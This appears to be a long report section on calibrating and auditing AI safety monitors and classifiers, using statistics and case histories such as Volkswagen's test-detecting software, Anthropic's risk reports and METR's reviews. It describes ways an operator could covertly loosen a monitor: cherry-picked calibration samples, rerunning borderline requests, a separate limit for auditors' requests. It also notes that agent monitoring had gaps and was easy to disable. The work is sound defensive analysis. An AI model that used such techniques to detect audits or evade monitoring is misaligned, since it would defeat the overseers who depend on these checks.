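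## Statistical evidence: how far a monitor's reading can be trusted

A correctly signed reading can be wrong even if nobody steals a key or redirects a connection. A monitor may score a harmless chemistry question 0.83 and a real request for help with a weapon 0.41, and the TEE will sign both scores. The Proof-of-Guardrail experiment showed that monitors make errors. Their error rates also change over time, so even an honest operator sometimes has to move the threshold.

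### False alarms against misses

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are bad. At its present threshold, the monitor catches 90% of the bad requests and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. The operator is considering a higher threshold:

| | Present threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests caught | 90 | 70 |
| Bad requests missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 500 |
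| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 12% |

The higher threshold avoids about 500 false alarms but misses 20 more bad requests. The present threshold is better if missing a bad request does more harm than 25 false alarms. That is plausible for weapons but not for spam, so an honest operator could defend either threshold.

The dispute is over who chooses the threshold and when. An operator that waits until the monitor has flagged those 20 requests can set the threshold to clear them from the record and cite the 500 false alarms as its reason.

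Developers can open their choice of threshold to criticism by stating how much weight they give each kind of error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions.

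These weights favour security more than they appear to, because they apply to rates and attacks are rare. In the invented traffic, one percentage point of misses is a single request, while one point of false alarms is about 10,000. The weights therefore treat one missed attack as equal to 1,000 false alarms, and the present threshold is clearly better under them. An operator should register its weights alongside the threshold, because outsiders can argue about the weights more easily than about the figure 0.70 alone.

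AI companies already move such boundaries openly, and in both directions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company accepted many false alarms when it launched Fable 5, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. An update in August 2026 then cut the number of blocked biology questions by about 85%, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. A rule that froze every boundary at launch would have kept most of those questions blocked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a tightening. After a report of a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, the company trained a classifier to block the behaviour, even though the report involved only routine defensive work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* tells developers that the company is still calibrating its classifiers and may occasionally flag legitimate work.

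### A threshold with a known false-alarm rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can set a threshold from good examples alone. The operator collects scores from n requests that it knows to be good, ranks them from lowest to highest, and chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate α. The threshold is the score with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 999 scores and a rate of 1%, k = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, and the monitor flags any request that scores above the 990th.

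If a new good request resembles the calibration requests, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 990th score only if it lands in the top ten, which happens 1% of the time. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the same formula to decide when a robot should switch to a fallback controller before it spills a bottle. The true rate can be below α, but by less than 1/(n + 1), as *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) notes for a similar alarm. The method needs at least 99 good examples for a rate of 1% and 999 for a rate of 0.1%, because with fewer, k is larger than n.

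The formula gives no assurance about misses. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, compared it with the usual practice of tuning a threshold on a labelled validation set. They used language models to detect phishing and spam, with a target of 1% false alarms:

| Classifier | Method | False alarms | Bad emails caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Validation set | 4.0% | 93.8% |
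| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | Validation set | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal thresholds met the target, but GPT-4o then missed so many bad emails that Bista and colleagues would reject it for this use. It returned only ten different scores, which left few places to put a threshold. Averaging scores over three runs, with some randomness in the answers, gave 105 different scores and raised the share of bad emails caught to 73.2%.

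Coarse scores can also mislead an auditor, so the number of verdicts a threshold change affects is a better guide than the size of the change. Claude never returned a score between 0.3 and 0.7. Raising its threshold from 0.35 to 0.70 would have changed no verdict, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.71 would have cleared every email that scored exactly 0.70.

The promised 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration samples an operator might draw. When Bista and colleagues calibrated a third classifier with only 100 good emails, the false-alarm rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points.

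An operator could exploit this variation by drawing ten samples of 999 requests, computing ten thresholds and registering the highest. The true false-alarm rate would then typically be about 0.6% instead of 1%, and the monitor would miss more bad requests. An auditor who repeated the calculation on the registered sample would get the same threshold and find nothing wrong. The operator should therefore freeze the monitor and then let someone else draw the sample.

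### When the traffic changes

All of this assumes that new good requests resemble the calibration requests. Formally, they must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new examples together would not change their joint probability. Bista and colleagues show that when this condition fails, the false-alarm rate is at most α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the two distributions (the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event). A distance of 0.05 would weaken a 1% guarantee to 6%.

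Measured false-alarm rates often miss their target by a wide margin. Bista and colleagues calibrated one classifier on Enron emails, tested it on another public collection, and got 2.1% false alarms instead of 1%. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) moved thresholds between 20 subject areas. A threshold that gave 5% false alarms in one area gave a median of 7% in the others, but 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile. The scores still ranked examples well in the new areas, so the detector had kept most of its ability to tell examples apart and only the threshold was wrong.

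*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a worse result for a guardrail that compares the text of AI agents' replies. The guardrail's calibrated threshold raised no alarms on 192 legitimate replies, but on new kinds of tasks it flagged 8% of one model's legitimate replies and 36% of another's. For the first model, the calibrated threshold also cut the number of real failures caught from 11 of 19 to 1. The operator would have lost most of the detections without getting the low false-alarm rate meant to justify the loss.

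*Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls a threshold's ability to keep its false-alarm rate on new traffic calibration transfer, and warns that curated collections of harmless prompts can differ greatly from what real users type. Anthropic's figures show a milder version of this problem. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The lower rates benefited users, but if the company was willing to refuse 0.1%, it could have lowered both thresholds and caught more attacks.

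A later version refused 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million. This rate includes both correct refusals and false alarms. If only 100 in a million requests were bad, as in the invented traffic, at least 400 of the 500 refusals would be false alarms.

That version also has more settings than a single threshold. A cheap probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier. The final score for that traffic is

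z = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives a request 2.0, the classifier gives it −1.0, and the threshold for the combined score is 0.5. With weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, the combined score is 0.65, which is above the threshold. Swapping the weights lowers it to 0.35, which is below the threshold. Raising the probe's own threshold would also loosen the monitor, because fewer requests would reach the classifier. A calibration artefact for such a system must include both weights and both thresholds.

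The length of a request can matter even more than its subject. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. Each probe kept one threshold throughout:

| Probe | False alarms, ordinary short requests | False alarms, ordinary long requests | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (weighted average over the prompt) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
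| MultiMax with 20 heads (takes the highest scores) | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention (highest average over a short window) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

In the first design, a long harmless text dilutes a short harmful passage. In the second, a single high-scoring word triggers an alarm, so longer prompts are more likely to trigger one. Kramár and colleagues chose the third design for further work, but it still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The first design misses nearly nine in ten long attacks, and an operator could leave this out by quoting only its short-prompt results, which would still be accurate.

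### When the model changes

An update to the model can shift every monitor score, even if the traffic stays the same. If an update lowers the scores by 0.1, the operator would have to lower its threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 to keep its monitoring equally strict. A dishonest operator may prefer to leave the threshold at 0.70, which loosens the monitoring while every hash still matches.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes that stay fixed while the model beneath them changes. It recommends measuring the false-alarm rate again after each update by running stored harmless prompts through the new model. If the rate has changed, the operator can compute a new threshold from 1,000 such prompts without labelling anything. This restores the false-alarm rate but not the share of attacks caught, so the operator must measure that separately.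 The operator must also keep the prompts themselves, because scores from the old model are useless for the new one.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes a method for security software in which each release converts its raw scores to a common scale. Each value on that scale corresponds to a fixed false-alarm rate, so a threshold keeps its meaning even if the equivalent raw threshold changes between releases. For an AI monitor, the artefact would contain the conversion, and an outsider could compare thresholds across versions. They would still need to check the conversion, since a false one could hide a looser threshold.

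Operators should therefore recalibrate when the system changes rather than on a fixed schedule. Bista and colleagues require recalibration after any change to the scoring model or its prompt. Hosted services appear to change often, judging by the configuration codes that Ristea and Mavroudis collected. Most of these changes probably have little effect on the scores, so an operator could automatically rescore the stored prompts after each one and recalibrate only if the false-alarm rate falls outside a range registered in advance.

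### The same request with a different score

A monitor can also give the same request two different scores even when nobody has changed anything. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. On a graphics processor, the order can depend on how many requests the chip is handling at once. Language models usually use 16-bit numbers, which are rounded much more coarsely.

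Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how often this changes a verdict. The experiment used 768 probes on three open models and varied the number of requests in a batch and the number format:

| What the probe read | Verdicts that changed between two runs |
|---|---|
| The end of the user's prompt | 0.076% |
| The 20th token of the answer | 2.8% |
| The 20th token, where both runs had produced the same text | 0.15% |
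| The 20th token, where the texts differed | 12.9% |

Most changes in verdicts come from changes in the text. A tiny rounding difference can make the model choose a different word that was almost as likely, which changes the rest of the answer. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varied, none of 201,960 verdicts changed. Khatri's study used small batches and tested probes for spam and positive film reviews. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to rounding differences, because they run at low false-alarm rates on harder examples.

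Differences between chip types are larger. *EigenAI* (2026), a system designed for exactly repeatable inference, produced identical outputs in every test on the same type of graphics processor, even on different machines, but none of its outputs matched exactly between NVIDIA's A100 and H100. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that, in one setting, 89% of a set of maths problems got different answer texts on at least one pair of chip types. More precise arithmetic reduces these differences proportionally but does not eliminate them.

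The number of verdicts that noise could change near a threshold is also roughly proportional to the size of the noise. Suppose 1,000 of a million readings are spread evenly between 0.69 and 0.71, and noise can move a reading by up to 0.0005. About 50 readings are then close enough to a threshold of 0.70 for noise to change the verdict. If the noise were a tenth as large, there would be about five.

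This noise does not affect the check of a signed record, because the verifier compares the signed reading with the limit and does not recompute it. The noise matters when an auditor scores a stored request again and gets 0.6998 where the record has 0.7003. The auditor should use the stored answer instead of generating a new one, use the same type of chip where possible, and allow a small tolerance.

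The verifier also has to choose how much deviation to tolerate. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a provider ran the promised model by repeating its work with the same random seed. More than 98% of tokens match exactly, and a statistic summarises how far the rest depart from the expected ones. The verifier flags a provider whose statistic exceeds a threshold calibrated on trusted hardware. With about 300 tokens, this test almost perfectly separates an honest provider from one that has compressed the model to 4 bits per weight.

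When Karvonen and colleagues calibrated on several types of chip together, the range of acceptable noise widened, and for one model they could no longer reliably detect a small change in temperature. They also left one software package out of the main calibration because its honest results differed about as much as those of a provider that had compressed part of the model's working memory. They say that users must decide which differences are acceptable. An operator that could set this tolerance after an audit would have another threshold to move, so the tolerance belongs in the registered artefact.

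Noise also helps auditors because it changes verdicts about equally in both directions. In Khatri's data, 6,671 verdicts changed one way and 6,813 the other. If an auditor finds 20 disputed readings near the limit, all 20 would favour the operator by chance only about once in a million cases. One likely explanation for such a result is that the operator reran borderline requests until they passed. The rules should therefore make the first reading final.

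### Recalibration that leaves evidence

An honest operator needs a way to change its threshold that a dishonest one would find hard to imitate. The following procedure builds on the log of changes described earlier:

1. **Notice.** The operator registers the proposed artefact, the reason, the error weights and a starting date a month ahead.
2. **Calibration.** It freezes the monitor, and an outside party draws fresh good examples to compute the threshold.
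3. **Approval.** An independent auditor measures both kinds of error at the old and new settings, using harmful examples that the operator has not seen, and signs the result.
4. **Parallel reporting.** For the whole month, the operator reports the verdicts under both settings, and the old ones count.
5. **Re-run.** It applies both settings to past readings and publishes the results beside the original verdicts, which stay in force.

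A month suits planned changes. The service can use different limits for responding to alerts and for reporting to a regulator, so if false alarms are blocking hospital staff today, the operator can stop blocking them at once and still report verdicts under the old limit until the month is over.

The auditor can detect a large drop in the monitor's performance with a small test. With 200 harmful examples, a monitor that catches 90% would flag about 180, and one that catches 70% would flag about 140, a difference far too large to be chance. Detecting a drop from 90% to 88% would take thousands of examples, so the monitor could be loosened in small steps without the auditor noticing. Each test should therefore also compare the new setting with the oldest one the auditor can still run.

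Cunningham and colleagues set a precedent for parallel reporting with a month-long shadow deployment that began in December 2025, in which a new system scored real traffic alongside the one in use. In the invented traffic, the old threshold gives 1,090 alerts in a million requests and the new one 570. The auditor needs to read only the 520 requests that the old threshold alone flags, of which 20 are bad. At two minutes each, this takes about 17 hours and shows the regulator what the change would let through.

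The work is harder when the model has changed as well. A probe reads the activations of one particular model, so producing the old verdicts requires running the old model, and running both models on all traffic could double the computing bill. A random sample would be enough to estimate the rates, though it might include few bad requests.

Re-running old requests through a new monitor can show whether a higher limit only reflects a change of scale or is actually looser. Suppose the operator replaces its monitor, explains that the new one scores everything 0.15 higher, and raises the limit from 0.70 to 0.85. Five hours that scored 0.62, 0.71, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.66 should then score 0.77, 0.86, 0.93, 0.98 and 0.81, and the same three hours should exceed the limit. If the new monitor instead gives the old requests roughly their old scores, all five hours pass, and the operator's explanation is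 false.

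## Case histories and rules: operators who set their own criteria

The operator that raised its limit from 0.70 to 0.85 was hypothetical, but real companies have been in a similar position. Carmakers calibrate the engines that regulators test, and AI companies write many of the criteria for judging their own models. These cases show that the risk is real but not how common it is, because they become public when somebody catches the company or the company announces what it did. Nobody has counted the companies that set their own criteria and behaved well, or those that cheated and weren't caught.

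### Volkswagen's two calibrations

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen a notice of violation concerning nearly half a million diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2015. According to the notice, software in the engine's computer detected emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test the software ran what Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", named after the dynamometer, the rollers a car drives on during a test, and the car met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. At other times it ran a "road calibration", and emissions rose to 10 to 40 times that limit, depending on the type of driving.

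Volkswagen made its cars behave differently in official tests than on the road, while the EPA's limit stayed the same. An AI operator could do something similar with a monitor that recognises an auditor's requests and applies a limit of 0.70 to them and 0.85 to everyone else's. If the artefact contained both limits and the rule for choosing between them, its hash would be the same whichever limit was applied. An auditor who read the artefact would notice the second limit, but probably not if the rule were buried in the monitor's compiled code.

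The discovery came from measurements that the software did not recognise as a test. Researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and in 2014 they reported high emissions from two Volkswagen models. According to the EPA's notice, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled the cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found little improvement. It and the EPA then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen could explain the results. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to detect tests.

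According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's guilty plea of January 2017, the company's employees told regulators and customers around 2014 that a software update would improve the cars' durability and emissions. But the update also used the angle of the steering wheel to recognise more accurately when a car was not being tested, so that the emission controls could switch off sooner. A public log of calibration changes would have recorded the update with the correct date and a plausible reason. Somebody would have had to test the cars on the road before and after the update to find out that the reason was false.

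### The calibration verification number

Cars sold in the United States already reported a checksum of their emission software when Volkswagen was selling these diesels. California's rules for on-board diagnostics, which the EPA's regulations draw on, require a calibration verification number from every reprogrammable engine computer that is critical to emissions or diagnosis. The computer calculates this number from its software and calibration values at least once per driving cycle. An inspector can read the number and an identifier for the calibration through the car's diagnostic socket, then compare both with a list the manufacturer supplies.

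Since July 2021, California's periodic emissions inspection has failed cars whose software comes from neither the manufacturer nor a state-approved supplier. This catches owners who install unapproved software to get more power. An owner can remove the physical evidence of tampering before an inspection, but must also restore the original software for the car to report the correct verification number.

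The number would not have exposed Volkswagen. The company's own software contained both calibrations and the switch between them, so a correct calculation would have given the expected number both on the rollers and on the road. The 2014 update would have produced a new number, which Volkswagen would also have put on the list. Like a hash, the number can reveal later tampering, but not a deception already present in the version the manufacturer declared.

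The verification number also offers weaker protection than the protocol described earlier. It has four bytes in the standard diagnostic message, which allows about 4.3 billion values, so somebody with an ordinary computer could search for altered software that gives the same number. California's rules require an algorithm that makes this difficult, but four bytes limit how difficult it can be. The computer under inspection also calculates its own number, so altered software could repeat the old one. A TEE improves on both points. It uses a much longer hash, and the platform, not the loaded software, computes and signs the launch measurement.

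Neither improvement deals with a manufacturer that cheats from the start. US rules address this through disclosure and testing. A manufacturer seeking approval for a car must describe and justify every feature that makes the emission controls less effective under particular conditions. Volkswagen broke this rule by leaving its switch out of the application. A week after the notice of violation, the EPA told all manufacturers that it might look for such devices by testing their cars under any conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. The EU later added a compulsory test on public roads.

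An equivalent rule for AI would require operators to declare every condition under which a monitor switches off, changes its limit or receives only part of a request. Auditors would still need test requests that resemble ordinary traffic, because disclosure alone depends on the operator's honesty. Under the rule, an undeclared second limit would be a violation whatever the motive, so auditors would not have to prove intent. Without it, an operator caught using two limits could say that the second was technically necessary.

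After the Volkswagen case, US authorities also brought cases over emission software against Fiat Chrysler, Daimler and the engine maker Cummins. Investigators chose these companies because something looked suspicious, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how many manufacturers cheat.

### Medical software that may change within limits

Carmakers must get approval for a calibration before they sell cars that use it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a harder problem with AI in medical devices, because manufacturers want to keep improving their software after it goes on sale. Requiring a new application for every improvement would be slow, but a manufacturer free to change its software at will could weaken it.

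Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer states in advance which changes it may make and how it will test them. If a change falls within the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without another application. Under the FDA's final guidance on AI devices, published in December 2024, a plan should have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol must cover the data, any retraining, the performance tests and their pass marks, and how updates reach users.

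Take an invented program that reads brain scans and alerts a doctor when its score for bleeding reaches 0.60. It raises too many false alarms, so the manufacturer would like a higher threshold. Its approved plan might contain these terms:

- The threshold may move anywhere between 0.50 and 0.65.
- The manufacturer must test the new value on 300 scans with confirmed bleeding, from hospitals that supplied none of the training data, and on 1,000 scans without bleeding.
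- The 95% confidence interval for the share of bleeds detected must lie entirely above 90%.
- The false-alarm rate must fall.

The manufacturer tries 0.65, and the program detects 282 of the 300 bleeds, or 94%. The confidence interval starts at about 90.7%, so the new threshold passes if false alarms have also fallen. If the program had detected 279 (93%), the interval would have started at about 89.5% and the threshold would have had to stay at 0.60. Moving to 0.70 would require a new application whatever the results, because 0.70 is outside the approved range.

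An operator of an AI monitor could register a plan of this kind in its calibration artefact. Everyone would know the permitted range before the readings came in, and the operator could react quickly to false alarms without asking permission each time. The FDA's arrangement also rightly gives the final decision on pass marks to an agency with no stake in the sales. The manufacturer proposes them, and generally needs a new application to change the plan itself.

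It gives less protection against a manufacturer that lies about its tests, since the manufacturer normally runs them, though the FDA can inspect the records afterwards. The recalibration procedure proposed earlier for AI monitors is stricter, because an outside party draws the examples. However, a pass mark of 90% is harder to define for most AI monitors than for medical software, because experts may disagree about whether a conversation was harmful, while doctors can usually establish whether a patient was bleeding.

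### Anthropic changes its commitments in public

No regulator like the FDA approves AI companies' safety criteria in advance. Anthropic wrote its own in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which committed the company to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. In February 2026, a third version removed this unilateral commitment. It separated the measures Anthropic would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should adopt, and committed Anthropic to regular public reports on risk.

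Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on, because they would set the pace of development. It also said that the science of evaluating models had not produced the clear boundaries the original policy assumed. A model could be too capable for the company to rule out a danger, yet the tests might not show that the danger was real.

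Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the change in a list of actions that cast doubt on Anthropic's commitment to safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and the reply by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin objected that the new policy abandons the promise to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk, and that a separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly decisions in favour of safety, such as strict biological safeguards and support for state AI laws.

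When the policy came out, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised a different concern with *Time*. Painter warned that without sharp thresholds, danger might grow gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. A company that has promised only to weigh all the evidence can give a reasonable explanation at every step, whereas it would have to explain itself at 0.71 if it had promised to stop at 0.70.

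Anthropic nevertheless made this change openly. It published the new policy with its reasons, and anyone can compare it with the old one and judge the company by either. This is very different from editing a threshold file and regenerating last week's report. Of the items in the log of calibration changes described earlier, the old text, the new text, the reason and the date are all public. The signature of an outside approver is missing because Anthropic needed nobody's permission.

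Anthropic has continued to adjust its criteria. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers would also need the dates of the test results to tell whether Anthropic changed the thresholds before or after it knew how its models would score.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

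In the same report, Anthropic also rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for models that existed by mid-July. METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

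Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to a security commentary on the public version by ai.rud.is (2026), about half of the tokens from Anthropic's agent software passed through a monitor at some point, and a further stage removed false positives and sent about 50 records of agents' work a week to researchers for manual review. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that the monitoring did not cover all agents and that there were simple ways to disable it, but it described those weaknesses only in the unredacted version. Earlier in the year, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking the system and had found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had since repaired.

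Anthropic withheld the details for a legitimate reason, to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. But signed readings and a registered threshold would not have revealed either problem to outsiders. If half the traffic never reaches a monitor, the records for the other half can still show the 0.70 threshold applied correctly every time. Attestation could help with the second problem if the agents' software would not run without a recent signed record from the monitor, since switching off the monitor would then stop the agents too.

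Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. Its feedback led to small wording changes and some clarifications but did not alter the conclusions.

Anthropic's clearest answer to doubts about outside scrutiny was to give METR better access, which it announced on 15 October, five days before the review appeared. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. The arrangement addresses complaints about access but does not rebut the findings on monitoring.

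The first results of closer access came on 5 November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report on this subject. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than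 "less than two".

Nobody changed a number here, and 1.97 is less than 2. But the public received only a verdict, and the reading was so close to the limit that a small error would have reversed the verdict. With the figure and its uncertainty, readers could have drawn their own conclusion. An attested verdict has the same problem if the reading stays secret, so an operator that keeps its readings private should at least disclose how many fell close to the limit.

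Outside evaluators do not fully solve this problem if the company controls what they can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a plausible concern. METR had secured the right to reveal that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. But the public cannot see the redacted evidence and still has to trust METR's reading of it, much as it would have to trust an auditor who alone could see a secret threshold.

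### Zero retention, according to the provider

Providers' privacy promises are an example of a self-declared criterion that nobody checked. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many companies that run AI models. Customers can restrict their requests to endpoints (a particular provider's service for a particular model) with zero data retention. Before November 2026, OpenRouter listed retention policies "as reflected in each provider's terms". Each provider wrote its own terms, and OpenRouter turned them into a label that customers relied on.

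The anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes how the security company Dragos tested such promises by sending about two million prompts to widely used AI services over several months. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a unique set of fake login keys for an empty cloud account. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use these keys, so any attempt to log in with one proved that somebody had read that prompt. Sending many prompts helped because a thief may try only a few of the keys.

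At least three providers showed signs of a leak. The Chinese edition of the same article, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), adds that all three learned of the intrusion from the researchers. At one, an intruder had taken every request Dragos sent during several short periods, and somebody tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero retention. These providers may not have intended to break their promises, but the label on the request was still wrong.

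On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers from its service and taken 125 endpoints off its zero-retention list. It removed some of those endpoints only as a precaution, so the figure does not show how many zero-retention promises were broken. OpenRouter said that it had found no breach of its own systems and had notified every customer who might be affected. It said it would require assurances and validation before restoring an endpoint to the list, and that it was adapting the researchers' method to run such tests continually. It was also checking network paths for providers that forward requests to third parties.

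This is much better than copying a label from the provider's terms, because someone other than the provider checks whether the promise is kept. Failing the test is strong evidence of a problem, but a provider can store every prompt and still pass if it never uses the bait.

The case also shows how much the wording of a criterion matters. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, replied to OpenRouter's findings on 24 November. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件*, it explained that a security system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, saved the addresses in a security log and automatically visited some of them. OpenRouter had marked some of these requests for zero retention. MiniMax disabled the system on the routes it had identified and deleted the saved addresses. It found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it examined.

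Whether this broke the rule depends on the version. One page of OpenRouter's documentation defines zero retention as "no routine storage after processing", and a provider could argue that a security log is not routine storage. OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* says that a provider will not store data "for any period of time", which rules out the log. A registered criterion should settle such a point before the dispute, just as a calibration artefact should state whether a score of exactly 0.70 is good or bad.

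Attestation could let a provider prove that it was running software that does not save prompts, but using TEEs does not by itself keep prompts private. Phala, one of the providers whose incident reports OpenRouter links to, already used TEEs, and Kang (2026) notes in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that an attacker could read requests there even though the hardware worked as designed. Approved software inside a TEE can still write a prompt to an outside log, and the quote will correctly identify the software that did it. Kang's group audited six TEE-based inference systems and found nine recurring kinds of failure. For instance, verification could succeed with the wrong model, with unchecked generation settings, or without evidence that the main processor and the graphics processor had worked on the same request.

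Kang proposes mathematical proofs about the software itself. One of two prototypes is a small program for running language models, with a proof that it cannot create, change or delete files and can send its output only through one designated channel. The proof covers any weights for a supported model layout, so new weights do not require a new proof. A similar proof could establish that a monitor compares every score with the registered threshold, which the hash of a compiled program cannot show. The other prototype runs a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so the approach is not yet ready for the large models that commercial services run.

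### What the EU AI Act requires

A law could require what these companies did voluntarily or under pressure. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It sets duties on logs, monitoring and modifications for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A company that operates both a model and its monitor may be a provider, a deployer or both.

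The Act as passed in 2024 would have applied these duties from 2 August 2026, with another year for AI in regulated products. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone them. Companies now have until 2 December 2027 to comply for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

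| Provision | Duty | What it means for a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime | A threshold change is not on any list of events |
| Article 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | The provider holds its own evidence |
| Article 26 | The deployer monitors the system and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | The deployer holds its own evidence |
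| Article 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's lifetime | A looser threshold may show up as more missed cases, if the provider measures them |
| Articles 3(23) and 43 | A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment | Only some threshold changes qualify |

Article 12 requires logs to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that support monitoring. A sensible provider would include changes to the threshold, because nobody can interpret the rest of the log without them, but the Act does not explicitly require this. It specifies what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must record the period of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match and who verified the results. A face-matching system reports a match when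 a similarity score reaches a threshold, but the list does not include that threshold. It also omits searches that produced no match, which an auditor would need to work out what a lower threshold would have caught.

The provider's technical documentation must describe relevant changes to the system over its lifetime, and its quality management must include procedures for handling modifications. Moving a threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 would normally be a relevant change, so a provider that left it out would be taking a legal risk. However, the provider writes this description itself, and the rules don't require an outside timestamp to show whether the entry was written before the readings were taken.

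Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a provider has declared that its system detects 90% of cases, raising the threshold so that it detects only 70% would probably count, because the Act sets requirements for accuracy and for declaring it. A fall to 89% might not. The provider makes the first judgement about whether a change counts.

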